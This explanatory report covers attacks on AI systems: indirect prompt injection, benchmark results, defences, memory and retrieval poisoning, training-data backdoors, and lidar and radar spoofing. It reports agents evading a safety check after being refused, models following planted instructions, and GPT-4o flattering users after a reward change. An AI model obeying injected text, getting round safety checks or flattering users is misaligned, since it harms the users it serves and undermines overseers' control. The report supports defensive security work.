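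Instructions can arrive through obscure channels, such as the short description that a bank transfer usually has room for. A transfer of €0.02 was enough to reach the assistant of bunq, a Dutch online bank. Transfers are much better authenticated than e-mail, since the bank knows which account paid. That helps investigators afterwards but doesn't make the description safe for the assistant to read.

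Criminals have started to use the method too, and phishing e-mails aimed at assistants were circulating in October 2026. When Google scanned the open web that year, it found mostly pranks and crude attempts, with little of the careful optimisation that laboratory attackers use. This suggests that most planted text today is far weaker than the text in the benchmarks, though Google could not find attacks sent to private mailboxes by scanning public pages.

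Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, the largest theft in which an AI tool played a part. Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack. An attacker can hijack a tool through something it reads, but also with a stolen password or a changed setting, so the theft is poor evidence about indirect prompt injection unless investigators establish that the tool followed instructions in content.

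### What a public competition found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

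Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Such strategies are useful to attackers, who usually do not know which assistant will read their message. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the competition, was the easiest to hijack.

Gray Swan then worked with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and the model developers to build a benchmark from the attacks that transferred best. The version Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Each score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of tries, averaged over the scenarios. The last column below shows the rates calculated from the one-try rate using the earlier formula for independent attempts.

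| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries | 15 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Fable 5.1's score is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Because that rate is rounded to 0.1%, rounding alone could explain the gap between 1.0% and 1.5%. The gap is too large for that in the other two models, so their successes seem to cluster in scenarios that are easier to attack. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where the success rate within 15 tries was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tasks that used other tools.

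Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, at 9.2% within 15 tries. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. Astra ran with its safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection, so the comparison probably understates Anthropic's lead. These results are all from September, and both companies have since released newer versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's new release.

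Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries, from an older edition with 28 scenarios. The table's figure of 4.8% is higher because Gray Swan had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, not because Opus 5 got worse. Fable 5's rate also more than doubled, from 2.8% to 6.5%. Against the old 2.0%, Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% looks like half of Opus 5's, but on the same edition it is almost four-fifths lower.

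With more tries, the independence formula is much less accurate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten tries and more than 99% with a hundred. Although 63% is still a bad result for the defender, the shortfall means that in many cases a hundred tries were no better than a few, because the model almost always resisted attacks with that goal.

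An attacker who writes to many people cares more about the total number of successes than about any one mailbox. If a message goes to *n* mailboxes and has probability *p* of succeeding in each, the expected number of successes is *n* times *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 0.1%, a message to 10,000 people whose assistants read it would work on ten of them on average. Most real messages would do worse, because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already been shown to work.

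### An attacker with two hundred tries

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that learns from models' responses to improve its attacks. The company trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against newer ones, making 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions, with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. The last column is again calculated on the assumption that attempts are independent.

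| Model and attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, older attacker | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, older attacker | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5, older attacker | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, older attacker | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
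| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | Off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | On | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 |

With the older attacker and the probes on, 22 of Fable 5.1's 40 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, while the formula predicts that about one would. In the other 18, attacks succeeded an average of about nine times per scenario. A developer who knew which scenarios those were could do much more good by fixing them than by slightly lowering the attack success rate in every scenario.

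The table also shows that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker as well as the model. The rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93% on the same scenarios when only the attacker changed. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet trained a better attacker. The probes cut Fable 5.1's rate per attempt by a factor of about four and a half against both versions of Shade, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell by 13 against the older version and by only two against the stronger one.

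Anthropic rightly calls this a highly permissive threat model. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a stranger writing to a company has no copy of its systems, and 200 failed messages might attract attention. But attackers can buy access to the same assistant, build an imitation of a typical office and practise there for as long as they like. Shade's training against older Claude models carried over to newer ones, which is evidence that such practice would help.

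Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures in coding came through its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The hacking classifier often fired on these tasks, and in the older attacker's test, 95% of the requests that received a valid response went to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and again resisted every attack. The classifier, meant to guard against malicious users, therefore sent many innocent users' requests to a model that outsiders could hijack more easily. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. With the probes off, the older attacker succeeded in only seven scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, which never used the fallback in that test.

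The fallback did not cause this damage on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded at about the same rate on both models. Results on a fixed set of attacks can hide a weakness that an optimised attacker finds. Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued this more generally in *The attacker moves second*. They designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

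### Zero in 129, and "never fully solved"

The headline result was better still in July 2026, when no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the model's system card. The same article says that OpenAI stated in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because the test covered a particular set of attacks, while OpenAI's statement covers any attack someone might devise in future.

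If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, finding none vulnerable would mean that the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger.

A newer browser test by Anthropic helps explain the zero. It has 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in seven scenarios and Fable 5.1 in ten. With the company's strongest safeguards on, neither failed in any. The protection therefore comes from the whole product, and a developer who builds a browser agent on the model alone should not expect it. The testers also did not adapt the attacks to the newer models or to the safeguards, and it was adapted attacks that defeated the defences Nasr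 and colleagues examined.

OpenAI's view is a judgment rather than a proven result. The best reason to accept it is that models still receive instructions and content in a single sequence. Attack success rates have fallen over the past year, but new attacks keep appearing. In late 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Anthropic's browser extension 1% of the time, and treated even that as a meaningful risk, which it is for an agent with access to a bank account.

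Companies also differ in what they disclose, so outsiders cannot always check a claim of progress. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared safety documents from the spring of 2026. Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's reporting has since improved. Fuller reporting can still mislead through its emphasis. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic disclosed weaker resistance to injection in that card but gave it little prominence, under a reassuring headline.

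### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

The most direct defence is to train a model on injection attempts until it treats planted instructions as information. OpenAI generates these attempts with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. GPT-Red was involved in both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from practice against the same attacker. The improvement was smaller on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, roughly threefold when attackers had up to 15 tries.

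OpenAI also gave each model a browsing task on a computer with a simulated message board, where messages urged agents to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

Models resist indirect attacks less well than direct ones, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this difference for GPT-5.6, and it persists in Astra, which resists 99.99% of direct attacks. A likely reason is that an agent cannot disregard what its tools return. If a user asks it to install a program by following the instructions on a web page, it has to follow them and still notice if one serves someone other than the user.

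Training a model to resist injected instructions requires strong attacks, because a model trained only on weak ones will resist only weak ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) found that several simple defences looked good against fixed attacks but did much worse against adaptive ones. Google also employs people to imitate real attackers against its office products, and catalogues what they find so that it can update the defences before criminals discover the same attacks.

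### Detectors and checks on actions

Detectors such as Anthropic's probes and Microsoft's Prompt Shields scan incoming content and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it from the user's request.

Hidden instructions are difficult to detect because legitimate content is also full of instructions. Colleagues write to ask for a report by Friday, and software manuals consist mostly of instructions. A detector has to distinguish sentences addressed to the reader from those addressed to the reader's assistant, and in an office where people expect assistants to handle their mail, a sender may have a legitimate reason to address the assistant. A strict detector would therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

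Checks on actions avoid part of this problem by looking at what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding product, combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an attack that makes a transfer look like part of the user's task might well fool both at once, which would push the combined rate closer to 10%. The browser results, in which no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, are encouraging on this point, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat both layers together.

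A check also has to work when the agent tries to get around it. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar check, called Auto-review, in which a second model can refuse permission for a risky command. In tests that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while Astra never tried. These tests involved no attacker, but an agent that retries after a refusal gives an injected instruction several chances to get through.

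### Asking the user

Many products ask the user to confirm before a consequential step, such as a purchase or an e-mail to a new address. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes confirmation as one of several defenses for Gemini, along with training, detection and the removal of suspicious links. In the e-mail example, a confirmation box showing the outsider's address and the messages about to be sent would probably have stopped the theft.

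This works only if the question appears and the user reads it. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask, and tested its effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall. Since the model itself decides when the policy applies, an injection that has already misled it may also lead it to skip the question. Confirmation is safer when ordinary software requires it whenever certain tools run, regardless of the model's judgment.

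People also don't read every approval box. Someone who approves forty harmless actions in a morning is unlikely to read the forty-first carefully, and each extra request takes away some of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

### Keeping data away from control

All the defences described so far make an attack less likely to succeed. A different approach is to design the software so that untrusted text cannot determine the agent's actions, even if a model treats all of it as true. This restores something like the separation between instructions and data that parameterised queries brought to databases.

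*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL. One model receives the user's request but none of the third-party content, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against a set of rules before any tool acts. For example, a rule might allow a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the e-mail in the earlier example contained a request to forward messages, the request might influence the second model's output, but the program would have no step for forwarding anything.

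Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences, likewise labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow.

The guarantee makes the agent less capable. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. The difference will be larger in work where the plan depends on what the content says. For example, when a user asks an assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the assistant can only get its plan from the messages. Someone also has to write the rules, which must be strict enough to keep data from leaking but not so strict that the user has to go back to clicking through approval boxes.

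Even perfect rules govern only where values come from and where they may go. If the user asks the assistant to pay a stranger's invoice that contains a false account number, the second model will extract that number correctly and the program will use it as planned. The system may then ask the user to approve a payment that looks exactly like the one they requested.

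## Content that persists in memory, feedback and training data

A planted instruction usually has no further effect once the conversation that contains it ends. It lasts longer if the assistant saves what it read, or if a developer later trains a model on it. *Data poisoning* means planting material in what a system learns from or stores to change its later behavior, which can happen long after the attacker has stopped being involved. Assistants have four main stores of this kind, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to clean: saved memory, shared collections of documents (the largest is the web), users' ratings of answers, and the text developers gather to train new models.

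### Saved memory

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot can save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. The assistant saves things when the user asks it to, and may also do so unasked. A stranger can add to this memory through indirect prompt injection. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who points out that the assistant may act on the planted item weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

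In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile document could plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The OECD's public register of AI incidents records the case as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* explains that Gemini would not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted data such as an e-mail or a shared document. The planted instruction avoided this defence by taking effect later, when Gemini was answering the user again. Google judged the risk low, partly because an attacker first had to trick someone into having Gemini summarise a hostile document. That is weak reassurance, since people often ask assistants to summarise documents from strangers. Gemini did show a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete it.

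Ordinary businesses now attempt something similar for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to influence what assistants remember. The links were typically attached to a button that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request that included an instruction to favour the company in future. OpenAI's rule about untrusted content gives little protection because the text arrives as the user's own message. Several attempts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts succeeded. It notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot.

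Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files in the user's project folder, and load some of these files at the start of every session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models in an imitation workspace. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files, but hostile text already in them could affect both the current session and later ones, so most of the experiments start with the hostile text in place. This is realistic because programmers often copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories, and so adopt any hostile instructions in them.

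The finding that outside content rarely gets into memory is less certain, because Gadgil and colleagues tried such attacks only in an initial exploration. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) focuses on these attacks, and according to Forkast, attacks using a single e-mail succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on one agent and 71.4% on another.

Saved memory is the easiest of the four stores to clean. Most assistants let users view saved entries, delete them or switch the feature off, and the change applies from the next conversation. Planted entries are hard to notice, though, because a false preference for one supplier looks much like a real one. Programmers who keep their agent's files under version control can at least see when a line was added.

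### Shared documents and the open web

A company's assistant often searches a collection of internal documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Anyone who can add or edit a file there can influence the answers every colleague gets once the software indexes the change. Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added five texts per target question to a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. So few texts are enough because the search passes only a handful of passages to the model.

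Some agents also share one memory among all their users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack on such a memory in which the attacker only asks questions as an ordinary user. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on three small models, but a later paper found the test conditions idealised, according to TechRadar.

An administrator can often find a bad document through the sources cited in a wrong answer, and can then delete it and rebuild the index. The web has no such administrator, and anyone can publish a page there. An assistant that searches the web may use that page within days.

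*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take to improve their health or fitness, spammed a Reddit forum to change what ChatGPT and Google tell people. The assistant reads and summarises such posts, as its user asked. The posts need not contain any instructions to a model, so a detector for injected instructions may not flag them.

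Companies in China sell this as a service. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that an invented smart wristband reached AI recommendation lists, and that marketers had presented nonexistent experts as hospital doctors. A provider typically asks the assistants about a product before and after a campaign, and considers the job done once the brand appears in their answers. Many customers are lesser-known brands that the assistants would otherwise rarely mention.

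This seems to work more easily when the web contains little else on the subject. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, which is too soon for a new model to have been trained on the posts, so the tools almost certainly found them by searching. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Posts about an invented concept have no honest pages to compete with, unlike posts on most real topics.

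The same explanation may account for a dispute about Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was flooding the web to reach AI systems. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested this by asking four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two-thirds of those. Another 30 answers cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim. Nearly all citations of the network were in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that these gaps, which they call data voids, explain most of the problem, rather than deliberate manipulation.

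The 5% is a rough estimate. Each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, so swapping one or two questions could change the result by several percentage points. NewsGuard's questions were narrower, and the researchers say its count included answers that flagged a claim as false. The two explanations can both be true, because someone who wants to mislead assistants can look for a data void and fill it, as the inventors of the fake concept did.

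By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites work from Cornell Tech on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source. A paid recommendation on a forum can use the same words a satisfied customer would. Google can rank a page lower or leave it out, but only the site's owner can delete it.

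### Users' ratings

Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Anyone with an account can press them, but a rating has no effect until the developer uses it to train a new version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and software scores them on several measures, called reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer chooses the signals and how much each counts.

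OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

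A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight *w* exceeds one-third, so a developer who raises *w* slightly, from 0.3 to 0.4, makes training reward flattery instead.

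OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That was weak evidence, because people who enjoy flattery when they rate responses will probably also enjoy it in a trial. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because it still had the old model. Removing the influence of particular ratings from the new one would have required more training.

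As far as is known, nobody attacked GPT-4o, and ordinary users simply rated answers as they pleased. A group seeking the same effect would probably need a large share of the ratings. In *Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attack survived training only if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the rated comparisons. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that would take a huge number of accounts, though perhaps far fewer for a subject people seldom ask about.

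Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, gave users more direct influence because it was designed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to, which produced some of its worst posts, so it is unclear how much it had learned. Today's assistants generally do not retrain themselves during conversations. Their developers can inspect feedback before using it, but any harmful material they miss reaches every user at once.

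### Text gathered from the web for training

Developers first train language models on an enormous body of text, much of it from public web pages, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a page might therefore contribute to this text, although developers filter what they collect. Any effect appears only when a new model comes out, often months later. Deleting the page in the meantime may not help, because developers work from stored copies.

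Security researchers worry most about *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would then have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below, and few could do so unnoticed.

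Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, an effect they chose because they could measure it during pretraining using perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

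The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack worked even on the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. The clean text also seldom, if ever, contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association.

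The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor is much more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but strangers on the web usually cannot add to fine-tuning data. Developers often get that data from contractors, so an attacker would have to be a contractor or infiltrate one.

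The study does not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training set themselves, so they did not test whether such pages would get past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and teaching an agent to take a harmful action might require more examples than teaching a model to produce gibberish. The result does mean that developers cannot rely on the quantity of clean text to make large models safe.

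A backdoor is hard to find after training because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. Developers can screen documents before training, search a finished model for odd behaviour, or train it further on clean text. In one of the study's experiments, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. However, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing clean examples into poisoned fine-tuning data can make a backdoor stronger.

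### Driving data and drone footage

Robotaxis record camera, lidar and radar data and the car's movements, and operators such as Waymo use these records to improve their software. Tesla asks its customers for permission to collect short video clips from their cars and trains its driving models on such clips. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said in 2021 that the company had written 221 triggers, or rules that select useful moments to collect, such as when the radar and camera disagree. Other carmakers collect less or use the data only for maps, so whether a customer's driving trains the next model depends on the maker and the owner's consent.

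To poison such a model, a driver would first have to produce a scene that the company's rules select. For a perception model, the company's staff and software then label the objects in the clip, so the driver controls the scene but not the label, whereas someone who contributes text to an assistant's training data controls all of that text. The protection is weaker for a model that learns to drive by imitating people, because the driver's own steering and braking serve as the labels. Such a model can also learn bad habits that nobody planted, much as OpenAI's model learned to flatter. Many drivers roll through stop signs, and a car trained to copy them without correction will do the same.

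No malicious poisoning of a deployed driving model is publicly known. Researchers poisoned a model in the laboratory as early as 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, trained a road-sign recogniser that worked normally but read a stop sign with a small marking as a speed limit. They controlled the training data, whereas an outsider would not control a car company's. A company that found a poisoned clip could delete it, retrain the model and send the new version to its cars as a software update.

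Consumer drones record flight logs and, if the pilot wishes, video. In 2024 DJI stopped letting American customers upload their flight logs to its servers. Armed forces have more reason than drone makers to collect such data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered two million hours of battlefield drone video, which developers can use to train AI. The opposing army influences what this footage shows, since it decides how to disguise its vehicles and where to put decoys. Analysts who know that a target was a decoy can label it as one, which makes it a useful training example.

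### Crowd-sourced maps and traffic reports

Members of the public can change the maps that drivers use much more easily than they can change a driving model. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the speed of phones on the road. In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin. Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as congested, which could have sent drivers another way. Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet do the same for carts.

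Typed reports can be abused in the same way. In 2016 the Washington Post described a man in Maryland who reported false accidents on his street to the navigation app Waze to keep commuters away. Waze blocked him after two weeks. False traffic data takes effect within minutes and usually disappears almost as fast, because real drivers keep supplying new measurements. It changes a car's route, but the car's sensors still determine whether the road ahead is clear.

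An edit to the map itself can last longer. In August 2018, several apps showed New York City under an antisemitic name after a vandal changed it on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The volunteers had already reversed the edit, but the apps used a copy from the mapping company Mapbox that still contained it.

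## What vehicles and drones perceive, and how it can be falsified

A car relies on its sensors to stay safe when its map is wrong, but anyone near the road can change the light and radio waves that reach them. A *physical adversarial attack* alters an object or scene so that a machine misperceives it, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. *Spoofing* means sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real.

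### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. It does not measure distance, so software has to use a lorry's apparent size, its position on the road or the difference between two cameras' views to estimate how far away it is. Lidar and radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed sign, so the vehicle needs the camera for both. Khan and colleagues note that cameras perform poorly in low light.

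Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of each laser pulse. The light travels to an object and back, so the distance is

*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. An echo that arrives after 200 billionths of a second comes from about 30 metres away. A nearby object adds many more points to the cloud than a distant one.

Radar also detects its own echo, but car radars usually send a continuous radio tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing tone has risen further, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance. If the object is moving, its speed also shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), so radar can measure speed without comparing successive positions.

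A camera therefore accepts any light that enters the lens, whereas a false lidar or radar signal has to resemble the sensor's own echo.

### Changing the scene or sending a false signal

The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers many ways of changing a scene. Printed patches on signs or vehicles can make a camera-based detector miss or mislabel an object, and a projector can sometimes do the same without anyone touching the object. Reflective or unusually shaped objects can mislead lidar. An attacker can also drive another car in a way that makes the victim's software mispredict that car's path. Most of these attacks require little or no equipment on the day, but the attacker must choose the design in advance, even though the victim's view changes constantly with distance, angle and light.

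Signal attacks need equipment aimed at a sensor that is often moving. Researchers have used lasers to add false points to a lidar's point cloud or to hide real ones. For radar, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) distinguishes jamming, which hides the echo in noise, from spoofing, which imitates it. The survey lists unnecessary emergency braking among the possible effects. Jamming and spoofing both become harder with distance because radio signals weaken. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, so a simple imitation no longer matches. However, Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on some of these models.

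Sound can disturb the motion sensors that keep a drone level, because they contain tiny mechanical parts that vibrate. The sound source has to be close and well aligned, and shielding or background noise can make the attack fail. Some flight controllers, such as Pixhawk, have several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may leave the others usable. Satellite receivers can also be spoofed, but they depend on an outside radio service and raise separate problems.

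### From a false detection to the brakes

An attacker may use a laser to add false points to a car's lidar data, to try to make the car brake hard for a vehicle that isn't there. The car will brake hard only if the false vehicle appears close to its path. A real vehicle at that distance would return a dense cloud of points, but the laser can add only a limited number within a narrow angle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating a false object less than five metres away remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. At longer range, a few points may be enough to fool the detector, but the car has more time to take further measurements before it needs to brake.

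Hiding a real object is also harder at close range. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers concealed an object from certain lidars at five metres, but the effect weakened at shorter distances.

A detection error also has to last, because a brief one may disappear before it reaches the planner. Tracking software typically waits until an object has appeared in several frames before treating it as real, and keeps a known object for a while when the detector misses it. One study of attacks on motion prediction found it much harder to sustain an error for six frames than to cause it in one.

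Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor to imitate a self-driving car, but complete driving systems have extra rules that can stop an attack. In one physical test, objects placed around a parked car caused the researchers' system to misjudge the car's position, predict that it would move and brake to give way. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, doesn't predict movement for objects below a certain speed, so according to Zhang and colleagues, it would not have predicted any for the parked car.

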